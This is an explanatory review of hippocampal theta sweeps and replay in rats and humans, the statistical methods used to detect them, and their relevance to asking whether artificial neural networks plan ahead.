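# Looking for hippocampal-style lookahead in artificial neural networks

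## What are hippocampal sweeps, and why look for them in artificial networks?

When a rat runs up the stem of a T-shaped maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain structure needed for memory and navigation, fire in a rapid sequence. The first cells to fire represent the rat's current location, and the last represent places it has not yet reached in either the left or the right arm. Each sequence takes about an eighth of a second, and then another begins. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found stretches of four or more sequences that alternated between the two arms, often while the rat was running at full speed. The arm that the cells represented did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn.

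Neuroscientists call this kind of sequence a theta sweep. Many of them interpret it as a sign that the animal is deliberating, trying out a path in its head before taking it, but this interpretation is contested. A similar question arises about artificial neural networks that choose moves in games or words in a sentence. A network might compute something about later moves or words before choosing the current one, or it might choose without looking ahead, and its output alone seldom shows which it did.

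### From place cells to theta sweeps

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mostly when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first described such cells in rats in 1971. Different cells have different fields, so a few dozen of them can cover a maze, and an observer who knows the fields can estimate the rat's position from the firing alone. Statistical rules that do this are called decoders. Sometimes the estimate is wrong because cells fire for a place where the rat is not. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, argued that much of this apparent noise is orderly, because the stray spikes of many cells indicate the same other location. This agreement across cells matters because one cell firing outside its field means little. A place field is an average over many runs, and Comrie, Frank and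 Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, point out that a cell's firing varies a good deal from one run to the next.

Grid cells also produce sweeps. They are found in the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus and supplies much of its input. A grid cell has many firing fields instead of one or two, and they repeat across the floor in a triangular lattice.

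Both kinds of cell fire in time with the theta rhythm, a regular wave of about eight cycles a second in the combined voltage of hippocampal tissue. Theta appears when a rat walks, rears, explores an object or gets ready to move. Of the 1,644 cells that Kay and colleagues checked, 90 per cent fired in time with it.

In 1993 O'Keefe and Michael Recce reported that this timing shifts as a rat crosses a cell's place field. The cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the field, then a little earlier on each cycle, until it fires near the cycle's start as the rat leaves. This is called phase precession. During a single crossing the shift is about 180 degrees, or half a cycle (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019, *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*). If a field is 50 centimetres long and the rat runs at 50 centimetres a second, the crossing takes one second, or eight theta cycles, and the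 cell fires eight or nine milliseconds earlier relative to the wave on each cycle. The phase shifts faster when the rat runs faster, so it tracks how far the rat has got through the field rather than how long it has been there.

Three place cells, A, B and C, might have overlapping fields along a track. When the rat is about to leave A's field, is halfway through B's and has just entered C's, A fires early in the theta cycle, B in the middle and C late. A's field is centred behind the rat, B's on it and C's ahead of it, so the positions represented by the successive bursts move from behind the rat to in front of it. With hundreds of cells, the movement is smooth. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, recalls working this out for a simulated population of 484 place cells and then confirming it in 4,488 spikes from 13 real ones.

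That derivation involves no search process. If each cell precessed independently, sweeps would follow automatically, and a sequence pointing ahead of the animal would be weak evidence that the brain was exploring possible futures. Whether independent precession is enough to produce sweeps is unsettled. Drieu and Zugaro describe two studies that suggest something has to coordinate the cells. In one, single cells precessed on a rat's first lap of a new track, but sweeps emerged only on the second. In the other, mice whose hippocampal region CA3 could not transmit signals kept their precession but lost their sweeps. However, a model by Angus Chadwick and colleagues with fully independent cells reproduced several findings that others had taken as proof of coordination, including that small random shifts in spike times damage sweeps more than they damage precession. Drieu and Zugaro's review does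 not list the first-lap and CA3 results among the model's successes, and those results look like the better evidence.

At a fork, unlike on a straight track, two sets of cells have fields ahead of the rat, one set in each arm. Only one set fires in a given cycle, and the simple account of precession does not explain why. Much of the argument about deliberation therefore concerns forks.

### Replay

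When the rat stops to eat, groom or sleep, the hippocampus switches from theta to sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity with a fast oscillation of around 200 cycles a second. During some of these bursts, place cells fire in an order that traces a path through a maze, which is called replay. Researchers first saw replay in sleeping rats, whose place cells fired in the same order as during an earlier run. David Foster and Matthew Wilson then found that the order could be reversed in waking rats, a discovery that *The content of hippocampal “replay”* (2018) calls groundbreaking. Reverse replay typically occurs when a rat has just arrived at a reward, and it starts at the rat's location and runs back along the path it took. Forward replay can occur just before a run and trace the path the rat is about to take. Replay can also start far from the rat, or trace a maze that the rat is no longer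 in.

In an example from Johnson, a rat sat at a feeder while the position its cells represented moved from the first turn of the maze through the whole course within 220 milliseconds. The rat needed 10 to 12 seconds to run the same route, so the replay was about 50 times faster.

| | Theta sweep | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Running, walking, and pauses during which theta continues | Rest, eating and other pauses, sleep |
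| Accompanying activity | Theta rhythm, about 8 cycles a second | Sharp-wave ripple, about 200 cycles a second |
| Duration | Within one theta cycle, about 125 ms | Typically 100–250 ms |
| Speed compared with running | About 10–15 times | About 20–40 times in older estimates |
| Starting point | At or just behind the animal | At the animal or far from it |
| Order | Mostly outward, from near to far | Forward or reverse |

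One has to look at the hippocampal rhythm to tell sweeps from replay, because their durations overlap and both can occur while the rat is standing still. In Johnson's recordings, rats that paused at the choice point of a maze still had theta in the hippocampus, and the sequences running out into the arms, about 0.15 seconds long on average, occurred with theta. When the same rats paused at a feeder, they produced ripples and replay.

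Researchers disagree about how fast replay is. Earlier work put it at about 10 metres a second, some 20 times a rat's usual pace. *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds* (Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) used a statistical model that allowed for slow and stationary sequences as well as fast ones, and found that slower sequences, at speeds closer to those of real movement, were the most common in data from ten rats. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* (Wu and Wei, 2026) fitted a different model to recordings from four rats. It classed only about 5 per cent of ripples as stationary, and most of the moving sequences went much faster than the animal. Both papers report fast replay but disagree about how common slower and stationary sequences are during ripples. Since the recordings and the models both differ, it is hard to say which paper is closer to the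 truth.

### Deliberation and habit

In neuroscience, deliberation is a computation in which an agent simulates what each option would lead to, compares the outcomes, and then acts. This is narrower than the everyday sense of consciously weighing options. An agent can instead act on something already stored, such as a habit or a learned value. Johnson relates this distinction to the one between model-based and model-free choice in reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from reward.

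A model-free agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, its estimate of how much reward will follow. After every step it nudges that number towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the situation the action led to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. To choose, the agent looks up the number for each available action and takes the action with the highest one, without representing where that action leads.

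A model-based agent has learned where actions lead. It holds a transition model P(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in s′ after doing a in s, and works out values when it needs them:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next situations. The agent can calculate the values inside the bracket in the same way, one step further ahead, and can repeat this for as many steps as time allows.

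Suppose a rat has learned a maze while hungry, with water in the left arm and food in the right, and one day it arrives thirsty. If it can represent what each arm contains, it can go left at once. If it relies on the values it stored while hungry, it will keep turning right until enough disappointing trips have lowered the value of that turn. Its behavior on the hungry days would have been the same in either case.

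Psychologists use the same logic in devaluation experiments, in which they spoil a reward and see whether a trained animal still works for it. Animals stop if this happens early in training but tend to carry on after long training, which suggests that control passes from deliberation to habit. Sweeps seem to follow a similar course. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) notes that forward sweeps appear early in learning and fade soon afterwards, as does vicarious trial and error, in which an animal pauses and looks back and forth. Deliberation should also take time, since it involves a search. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (2021) cites earlier work showing that rats and mice take longer over offers that are only just worth accepting.

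This evidence hints at deliberation, but a sweep supplies at most a representation of a place the animal might go. Deliberation also needs a value for that place, a comparison with the alternative, and some effect on the choice. It is also uncertain whether a sweep represents a possible destination at all. Comrie and colleagues point out that firing for the left arm could represent a future visit, a remembered visit, or the place without reference to any particular time. Mesa (2026) reports in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* that three recent studies found that sweeps scan left and right by default and turn towards a goal when the animal has one, so what a sweep represents may depend on what the rat is doing.

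### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function to get its activation. The activations of a whole layer are h = f(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W the weights and b a set of constants. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should represent. The activations of these layers are the network's hidden states.

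A recurrent network computes its hidden state from its previous hidden state and the new input: h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b), where U is a second set of weights. Some game-playing agents repeat this update several times before each action. Each update is called a tick, and the ticks between actions are perhaps the closest equivalent in a network to a rat's pause at the fork.

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass over the text so far gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, later passes can draw on activations computed at earlier tokens. So information about a word still to come could build up across the layers of one pass, or be stored in the activations at one token and used at a later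 one.

There is some reason to expect artificial networks to process space in ways that resemble the brain's. Burgess mentions work by Demis Hassabis and others in which recurrent networks, trained only to predict the video input of a moving agent, learned a mechanism similar to one that Burgess and his colleagues had proposed for spatial memory. But that work concerns how a network represents space, and a network can have something like a map without using it to look ahead.

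The question has practical importance for people who study AI. A game-playing network outputs a move, and a language model outputs a token. If either first predicted and compared the consequences of several options, it did so in its activations, and the output doesn't record it. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may leave out some of what the network computed. Someone who checks a system by reading its output could therefore mistake a planner for a system that only repeats learned responses. The mistake would matter most when circumstances change, because a system that models consequences can find a new route to an old goal in a situation its training never covered, as the thirsty rat does when it goes left on the first try.

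## How are sweeps and replays detected in brain recordings?

Researchers infer a sweep or a replay from the spikes of many cells. They record the cells while the animal runs, work out where on the maze each one fires, and use that map to estimate a position for every few milliseconds of activity. Then they score how well the estimated positions form a path and check whether scrambled data scores as well. Every step involves choices, and in one set of recordings the share of ripples that seem to contain a path ranges from under a quarter to about nine-tenths, depending on the method.

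### From spikes to a decoded position

Many of these recordings come from tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires lowered into the hippocampus. A cell's spike has a slightly different size on each wire, so software can sort the spikes by cell. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had data from about 105 place cells per rat. Sorting discards spikes that could belong to more than one cell. Denovellis and colleagues avoided this loss by relating the shape of each spike directly to the rat's position.

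Next, the researcher makes a firing-rate map for each cell by splitting the track into short bins, counting the cell's spikes in each, dividing each count by the time the rat spent in that bin, and smoothing the result. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* (2017) used 2-centimetre bins and made a separate map for each running direction. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) used only spikes from periods when the rat was moving at 4 to 50 centimetres a second. Without a limit like this, spikes from replay during pauses would be included in the map later used to detect replay.

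The decoder then runs this relationship backwards, from spikes to position. The standard version assumes that each cell's spikes arrive at random, at the average rate in its map, and independently of the other cells' spikes (a Poisson process). Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | n) = C · P(x) · [ ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ ] · exp( −τ Σ fᵢ(x) )

Here x is a position, τ is the length of the time bin, and n is the list of spike counts in that bin, with nᵢ the count for cell i. fᵢ(x) is cell i's average firing rate at x, taken from the rate map. P(x) is the prior, the probability of x before looking at the spikes, and it is often the same for every position. The product ∏ and the sum Σ run over all the cells, and C scales the probabilities so they add up to one. The product is large at positions where the active cells usually fire. The exponential lowers the probability of positions where the cells as a group usually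 fire a lot, because silence is evidence against those positions.

Suppose cell A fires at 20 Hz in the left arm of a maze and at 1 Hz in the right arm, and cell B does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond bin, A fires once and B doesn't fire. The two cells' rates add up to 21 Hz in either arm, so the exponential cancels. The likelihood ratio is then 20 to 1 in favour of the left arm, and with equal priors the left arm has a probability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If each cell had fired once, the two arms would be equally likely. If A had fired twice and B not at all, the odds would be 400 to 1 in favour of the left arm.

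That last figure overstates the certainty for real cells. Place cells tend to fire in bursts, so a second spike a few milliseconds after the first adds much less information than the formula assumes.

This decoder is also limited to two answers, the left arm or the right arm, however many cells are recorded. If the rat were recalling its home cage, and cell A happened to have a field there as well, A would fire and the decoder would still give the left arm 95 per cent. A researcher can include more places, but the probabilities always sum to one over the places included. For example, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, simulated sweeps that took no account of the shape of a T-maze, and a standard decoder still assigned them to the maze's arms.

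Researchers test a decoder's accuracy by comparing its estimates with the rat's actual position while it runs. Yu and colleagues got a median error of about 13 centimetres with 200-millisecond bins. But a theta cycle lasts only about 125 milliseconds, so to decode sweeps they used windows of one-sixth of a cycle, or 14 to 28 milliseconds, and moved the window forward by a quarter of its width at a time. These windows hold around a tenth as many spikes as the bins in the accuracy test, so a single decoded point in a sweep is less certain than the 13-centimetre error suggests. They compensated with a large sample of 137,651 sweeps from five rats.

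Yu and colleagues analysed the run of decoded positions that extended furthest forward in each cycle. This selection itself makes outward movement likely, so the informative measurement is the sweeps' direction. They compared the directions with 10,000 shuffled versions.

### Scoring a path

Theta marks where each sweep should begin and end, but replay has no regular clock, so researchers first pick out candidate events. Takigawa and colleagues looked for bursts in which the combined firing of all cells rose more than three standard deviations above its average while the rat was nearly still. They kept bursts of 100 to 750 milliseconds with at least five active place cells, and usually also required a ripple. Requiring a ripple can exclude real events. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found replay without ripples in rats searching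 an open arena.

Decoding a candidate event gives a grid of probabilities, with time along one side and position along the other. A replay should look like a diagonal streak across it. One common score comes from fitting a straight line. A program tries many starting points and slopes, each slope corresponding to a constant speed, and for each line it averages the probability that lies close by:

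R = (1/T) Σ P(position within d of the line at time t)

T is the number of time bins and d is a tolerance, for example 10 centimetres. If an event has five bins with 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 of their probability near the best line, its score is the mean, 0.7. The method assumes that the represented position moves at a constant speed, so a replay that slows down, turns round or jumps will score badly even if every position in it is clear.

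Weighted correlation is less strict. It measures how consistently position rises or falls with time, and counts each combination of position and time in proportion to its decoded probability:

r = cov(x, t) / √[ cov(x, x) · cov(t, t) ]

In this formula, cov is the weighted covariance, x is position and t is time. A perfect diagonal gives 1 or −1, and no trend gives 0. The score doesn't require constant speed, but it can be high even without a continuous path. If the decoder puts an event at one end of the track for three time bins and at the other end for the next three, the correlation is 0.88, even though the decoder never put it anywhere in between. Some researchers therefore also reject events in which the position jumps too far between neighbouring bins.

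An older scoring method, which doesn't require decoding, tests whether cells fired in the same order as their place fields along the track. The result depends heavily on which spikes are used. When Takigawa and colleagues used every spike, about 17 per cent of deliberately scrambled events passed a test that should have let through 5 per cent. When they used only each cell's median spike, close to 5 per cent passed.

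### What a shuffle test compares

A score of 0.7 means little by itself, because the search for the best line will find a fairly good fit in noise too. So researchers scramble each event, often 1,000 times, and score every scrambled version the same way. If the real event scores higher than 95 per cent of them, they count it as a replay. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they scrambled the events.

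| Shuffle | What it destroys | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each cell's spikes in time | The order in which cells fire | Each cell's spike count and most of its bursts; all place fields |
| Shift each cell's place field along the track | The order of the fields | All spike times; the shape of each field |
| Swap cell identities | The match between a cell's spikes and its field | All spike trains and all fields |
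| Shift the decoded position in each time bin | The alignment of neighbouring bins | How sharp or blurred each estimate is |
| Reorder the time bins | The order of events, and any smoothness from bin to bin | Everything the cells did within each bin |
| Replace bins with bins from other events | The order within the event | Any general tendency to represent certain places |

Takigawa and colleagues compared four shuffles for detecting replay, and reordering the time bins was the most lenient. This is partly because a burst of spikes often runs over from one bin into the next, so neighbouring bins in real data resemble each other even when they don't belong to a path. Reordering breaks up this resemblance, which makes the real event look unusual by comparison. Shuffling the spikes or place fields before decoding worked better.

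Many studies require an event to pass more than one shuffle test, because each shuffle rules out a different chance explanation. *VTA neurons coordinate with the hippocampal reactivation of spatial experience* (2015) shifted the decoded positions to check that they lined up. It also built artificial events from bins of other events, to check whether a preference among the cells for some parts of the maze could explain the result.

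The choice of shuffle can decide whether an analysis detects a phenomenon. Some researchers have reported preplay, which is firing during sleep that matches a track the animal has not yet seen. Wu and Wei looked for it in 6,749 ripples from four rats. The sequences were more path-like than the same events with their time bins reordered, but not significantly more path-like than events with swapped cell identities or shifted place fields. So the activity had some temporal order, but there was no good evidence that the order matched the track.

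Testing thousands of events also produces false positives. Takigawa and colleagues had 4,643 candidate events from pauses on two tracks. If none had been a replay, a threshold of 5 per cent would still have classed about 230 of them as replays of each track, or roughly 450 in all. The number grows if a researcher tries several possible routes and keeps the best, unless the scrambled events go through the same selection. A paper could therefore report hundreds of significant events without having detected any replay, so the evidence for replay is how far the count exceeds the count from scrambled data.

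### Judging detectors without a known answer

Researchers can check a decoder against camera footage while a rat is running, but they have no independent record of what the rat's brain was representing during replay. Human judgement doesn't help much, because the people who scored events by eye for *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns* (2018) disagreed with each other. The paper argues against sorting events into replay and non-replay, and recommends giving each one a graded score.

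Takigawa and colleagues partly solved the problem by having each rat run on two different tracks. They first selected events by the order of the decoded positions, as usual. Then, ignoring order, they summed the decoded probability for each track, using only cells with fields on both. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sums shows which track the event matches better. They put this log ratio on a common scale by comparing it with values computed after randomly swapping each cell's two fields or leaving them alone. If the selected events are real replays, those detected as track 1 sequences should also match track 1 better on this second measure, and likewise for track 2. If they arose by chance, the difference between the two groups should be about zero.

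They also made fake events by swapping the cells' identities and counted how many passed as replays. The rate should have been 5 per cent, but it ranged from 2 to 18 per cent across the methods they compared. With a common method, weighted correlation with two shuffles, 7.5 per cent of fake events from pauses on the tracks passed, as did 8.7 per cent of those from rest and sleep afterwards.

Those rates apply to each track separately, so with two tracks the method would accept about 15 per cent of non-replays from pauses. It accepted about 40 per cent of all candidates from pauses, so up to a quarter of the accepted events could be false.

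After the researchers adjusted every method to a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the methods agreed much better. The difference between the tracks was about 2 standard deviations for events during pauses on the track, about 1 for rest and sleep afterwards, and about 0 for rest and sleep before the rat had seen the tracks. The last result agrees with the stricter two of Wu and Wei's three tests for preplay. Using more than one shuffle also worked better after the adjustment. Before it, about half of all candidate events passed with one shuffle and 40 per cent with two. At the same false-positive rate, 32 per cent passed with one and 35 per cent with two. Rejecting events with large jumps helped less than using a stricter threshold.

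The ripple requirement mattered mainly for rest and sleep. When ripples were weak, events from those periods could not be told apart from fakes, but events during pauses on the track still favoured the correct track. That fits with Widloski and Foster's replays without ripples, which also came from rats performing a task.

The two-track check is good evidence that an event involves the cells of a particular track, but weaker evidence about the order in which they fired. If the cells of track 1 became active together in no particular order, and the event passed the sequence test by chance, the second measure would still favour track 1.

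### State-space decoders

The methods described so far decode each time bin separately and look for a path afterwards. A state-space decoder does both at once. It treats the represented position as a hidden quantity that changes over time according to a stated rule, and combines that rule with the spikes:

P(xₜ | spikes up to t) ∝ P(spikes at t | xₜ) · Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ₋₁ | spikes up to t−1)

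The sum is over all possible previous positions xₜ₋₁. The movement rule P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) gives the probability of moving from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ in one time step.

In the two-arm example, the left arm had a probability of 95 per cent after the first bin. If the movement rule assumes a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same arm from one bin to the next, the left arm's probability before the second bin's spikes are counted is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 86 per cent. If A and B then fire once each, those spikes favour neither arm, and the estimate stays at 86 per cent. A decoder that treats each bin separately would return 50 per cent. Using context allows much shorter time bins, but some of the smoothness of the decoded path comes from the movement rule.

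Denovellis and colleagues used time bins of 2 milliseconds. Bins of 20 milliseconds are a poor fit for fast or variable sequences because, with position bins of 3 centimetres, the represented speed can change only in steps of 1.5 metres a second. Their decoder has three movement rules. Under the stationary rule the position stays the same, under the continuous rule it usually moves somewhere nearby, at up to about 25 metres a second, and under the fragmented rule it can jump anywhere. At each step there is a 98 per cent chance of keeping the same rule, so a rule lasts 100 milliseconds on average. The decoder outputs a probability for each position and each rule, and a mixture of the stationary and continuous rules indicates slow movement. It then goes back over the event and uses later spikes to revise earlier estimates.

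Of 25,844 ripples, 86 per cent contained a period in which the represented position was stationary or moved smoothly. Only 17 per cent contained a period of clearly continuous movement, which is consistent with older estimates of how common replay is.

Krause and Drugowitsch (2022), in *A large majority of awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples feature spatial trajectories*, used a related method on rats searching for food in an open arena two metres square. They cite Tingley and Peyrache (2020) for the criticism that the usual detection rules pick out only the most conspicuous paths. In an open arena, for example, such rules may require a minimum distance between a path's start and end, which excludes short paths however clear they are.

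Krause and Drugowitsch compared five models of how the represented position might move, instead of setting thresholds. Two of these produce paths. In the diffusion model each step is random, and in the momentum model the velocity changes gradually, as it does in a running animal. In the other three, the position stays fixed, scatters around one spot, or jumps at random. For each ripple, they calculated how probable the recorded spikes would be under each model, averaged over every route the model allows. This averaging penalises flexible models, because a model that could produce almost any pattern of spikes gives little probability to the one recorded.

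| Analysis | Recordings | What counts as a path | Share of ripples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older distance rules, from Krause and Drugowitsch | Open arena, 4 rats, awake | Decoded positions meet fixed criteria | 22.8% |
| Krause and Drugowitsch | The same | Diffusion or momentum explains the spikes better than the other models | 89.7% |
| Denovellis and colleagues | W-shaped track, 10 rats, awake | Any period of continuous movement | 17% |
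| Wu and Wei | Straight track, 4 rats, awake | At least 20 ms of drift or diffusion | 49.7% |

The first two rows of the table use the same ripples, so the increase from 23 to 90 per cent comes entirely from the change in method. Some of the additional paths are surely real, because the old rules discarded short paths by design. Krause and Drugowitsch also simulated spikes from each of their models and found that the analysis could reliably tell the path models from the others. When they shuffled the cells' identities or moved the place fields, the momentum model no longer dominated.

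Still, comparing models shows only which of the tested models fits best. The best model for each ripple explained about 23 per cent of the variation in spiking, about 10 percentage points more than the model with random jumps. Krause and Drugowitsch consider this normal for noisy recordings, and it probably is, but the unexplained variation could include activity that none of the five models describes. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (2026) recommends methods that find repeated sequences without any map of behaviour, though it acknowledges that these can also pick up sequences unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

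State-space decoders need shuffle tests as much as older methods do. When Denovellis and colleagues shuffled their data to completely break the link between spikes and positions, their decoder classified only 9 per cent of ripples. But with a gentler shuffle that kept bursts and other local patterns, 71 per cent of ripples in one session still appeared to have coherent spatial content, compared with 99 per cent in the real data. In a second session, the figures were 63 and 95 per cent. So bursts alone could produce much of the 86 per cent reported for all ten rats.

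Wu and Wei made this point about stationary events. In their awake data, 53 per cent of ripples had more than 50 milliseconds of apparently stationary activity. The figure was 44 per cent after they swapped the cells' identities or moved the place fields, and 56 per cent after they reordered the time bins. These results would be expected if a single cell often fires repeatedly during a ripple, because the decoder will then return one fixed place wherever that cell's field is. Wu and Wei base their low estimate of stationary ripples on the excess over chance, which is at most 9 percentage points and is a strong argument against taking the raw percentages at face value.

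### Measuring alternation between theta cycles

A path score applies to one event at a time, so researchers have to compare theta cycles to detect alternation, such as sweeps that go left in one cycle and right in the next. The theta-skipping index does this, and it needs no decoder for a single cell.

The calculation starts with an autocorrelogram, a count of how often a cell fires at each delay after one of its own spikes. In the version that Nakano and colleagues use, p1 is the average count at delays of 60 to 180 milliseconds, which covers the next theta cycle. The average count at 180 to 300 milliseconds, the cycle after that, is p2. The index is

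(p2 − p1) / max(p1, p2)

If p1 is 4 and p2 is 16, the index is (16 − 4)/16, or 0.75, which means the cell mostly skips a cycle and fires on the one after. The index is 0 for a cell that fires equally in every cycle and 1 for a cell that never fires in the next cycle but does fire in the one after.

The same formula works for pairs of events. If the first event is a sweep into the left arm and the second is a sweep into the right arm, alternation produces many pairs one cycle apart and few two cycles apart. With the counts reversed, so that p1 is 16 and p2 is 4, the index is −0.75. A strongly positive value indicates skipping in a single cell, while a strongly negative value indicates alternation between two arms.

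To compare the cells with chance, Nakano and colleagues shuffled the order of the theta cycles 1,000 times but kept the timing of spikes within each cycle. Keeping that timing matters because nearly all these cells follow theta, and a shuffle that destroyed the rhythm would make any rhythmic cell look remarkable. A cell counted as skipping if its index was above 95 per cent of the shuffled values, and under a stricter rule the index also had to exceed 0.5. The index measures only regular alternation, so a high value could come from an animal comparing two options or from an automatic rhythm that would continue even if there were only one way to go.

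### Replay in human recordings

Surgeons rarely place electrodes inside a human brain, so most research on human replay uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG has millisecond timing but cannot pick out place cells. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (Liu, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that looks for sequences of decoded pictures instead of decoded positions.

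Suppose volunteers learn that four pictures belong in the order A, B, C, D. The researchers first record brain activity while each picture is on the screen, and train a decoder to recognize the response to each one. They then apply the decoders to activity recorded during rest, which gives a table X with a row for every moment and a column for every picture. Each entry shows how strongly the activity at that moment resembles the response to that picture. Any states decoded over time could fill such a table, including those from an artificial network.

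The next step is to test whether one picture tends to follow another after a fixed delay Δt, for instance 40 milliseconds. For each picture j, a regression predicts its strength at the later time from the strengths of all the pictures now:

Xⱼ(t + Δt) = Σ Xₖ(t) βₖⱼ

The sum runs over the pictures k, and the weight βₖⱼ measures how well picture k predicts picture j. Brain signals change slowly, so if A and B tend to be active together, A now will predict B a moment later even if there is no sequence. Including all the pictures in the regression removes most of this false effect, because the regression then accounts for B's present strength.

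A second regression compares the weights with the order the volunteers learned. It has one term for the forward steps (A to B, B to C, C to D), one for the backward steps, one for pictures predicting themselves, and a constant. If the three forward weights average 0.03, and the backward weights average 0.01, as do the other weights between different pictures, then the forward term is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 and the backward term is 0. Liu and colleagues call this quantity sequenceness and calculate it for every delay of interest.

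To test the result, researchers shuffle the labels of the pictures, so that the supposed order might become C, A, D, B, and leave the brain signals unchanged. Shuffling time instead would make the signals much less smooth than real ones and produce many false positives. Researchers usually don't know the right delay in advance, so they take the highest sequenceness at any delay in each shuffle and require the real result to exceed 95 per cent of these maxima.

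Sequenceness is averaged over a whole recording, so it cannot identify a particular replay. Its basic form also adds up separate pairs, so A to B in one minute and B to C in another would look the same as a run through the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues, however, also describe an extension that tests for longer sequences.

*Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (Kern, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) found that TDLM can miss a large amount of replay. Volunteers learned connections among ten pictures and then rested for eight minutes. In the 21 people whose data were good enough to use, the decoders identified the picture on the screen 42 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. TDLM detected no significant sequenceness in either direction during the rest period.

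To find out whether the test could have detected replay, Kern and colleagues inserted artificial replays into recordings made before the volunteers had seen any pictures. Each replay consisted of brain patterns from the picture-viewing task, spaced 80 milliseconds apart. The method needed about 80 replays a minute to reach the more lenient of two significance thresholds, and about 130 to reach the stricter one. When they used entirely artificial data, as earlier tests of the method had done, 9 and 13 a minute were enough. Real recordings contain background rhythms that the artificial data lacked, and the artificial picture patterns were also much easier to tell apart. Even the more realistic simulation may have overstated the method's sensitivity, since the brain probably responds more weakly to a remembered picture than to one on a screen.

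The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether the volunteers replayed what they had learned. It also doesn't show that earlier positive findings were wrong, since those studies used different tasks that may have produced more replay. Links between sequenceness and behaviour are a more serious concern. Kern and colleagues added more artificial replays to the recordings of volunteers with poorer memories, and could not detect the relationship even at 200 replays a minute. Sequenceness varied so much between people before any replay was added that some with no added replays scored higher than others with 160 a minute. They estimate that a study would need about 160 participants to detect the link reliably, even with frequent replay and the strongest relationship they tried.

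## What links sweeps at choice points to deliberation?

Rats often pause at a fork and look back and forth before setting off. Robert Yerkes described the behaviour in early maze experiments, and Karl Muenzinger later named it vicarious trial and error, as if the animal were trying out the paths without walking down them. Most arguments that sweeps reflect deliberation start from the finding that they occur when rats hesitate in this way.

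### Vicarious trial and error

In the 1930s, Edward Tolman watched rats learn to choose between a black curtain and a white one. They looked back and forth more as they began to learn the difference, and less once they knew it well, according to Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*. Later studies cited by Stout, Hallock and colleagues (2022), in *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, fit this pattern. In one, rats began looking back and forth when researchers moved the reward to the other arm of a T-maze. In two others, rats hesitated more when they had to navigate by place than when they could repeat a fixed turn.

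Early researchers counted these episodes by eye. Many now track the rat's head on video and add up its changes of direction:

IdPhi = Σ | φ(t) − φ(t−1) |

Here φ(t) is the direction of head movement at time t, and the sum covers one pass through the choice point. A rat that turns smoothly to the right through 90 degrees scores 90. If it first swings 40 degrees to the left and then turns back to the right, it scores 40 + 130, or 170. Passes with high scores count as hesitation, but there is no natural cut-off. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* (Miles, Kidder and colleagues, 2021), about a fifth of trials qualified. Miles and colleagues caution that the behaviour may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

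One of Stout and colleagues' own results supports that caution. They silenced the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the hippocampus with the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and control. The rats did not hesitate more often overall. They did hesitate more on repeated errors, when some of them kept returning to an arm they had just found empty, so hesitating at the fork did not help those rats choose.

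Bett and colleagues tested whether the behaviour depends on the hippocampus. Their maze forked twice and led to four boxes, one of which held food. A rat searched until it found the food, had nine more trials with the food in the same box, and then searched again when the food moved. The rats had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box, which made a wrong choice take more effort. Six rats had hippocampal lesions, which destroyed about 60 per cent of the cell layers on average, and five had sham operations.

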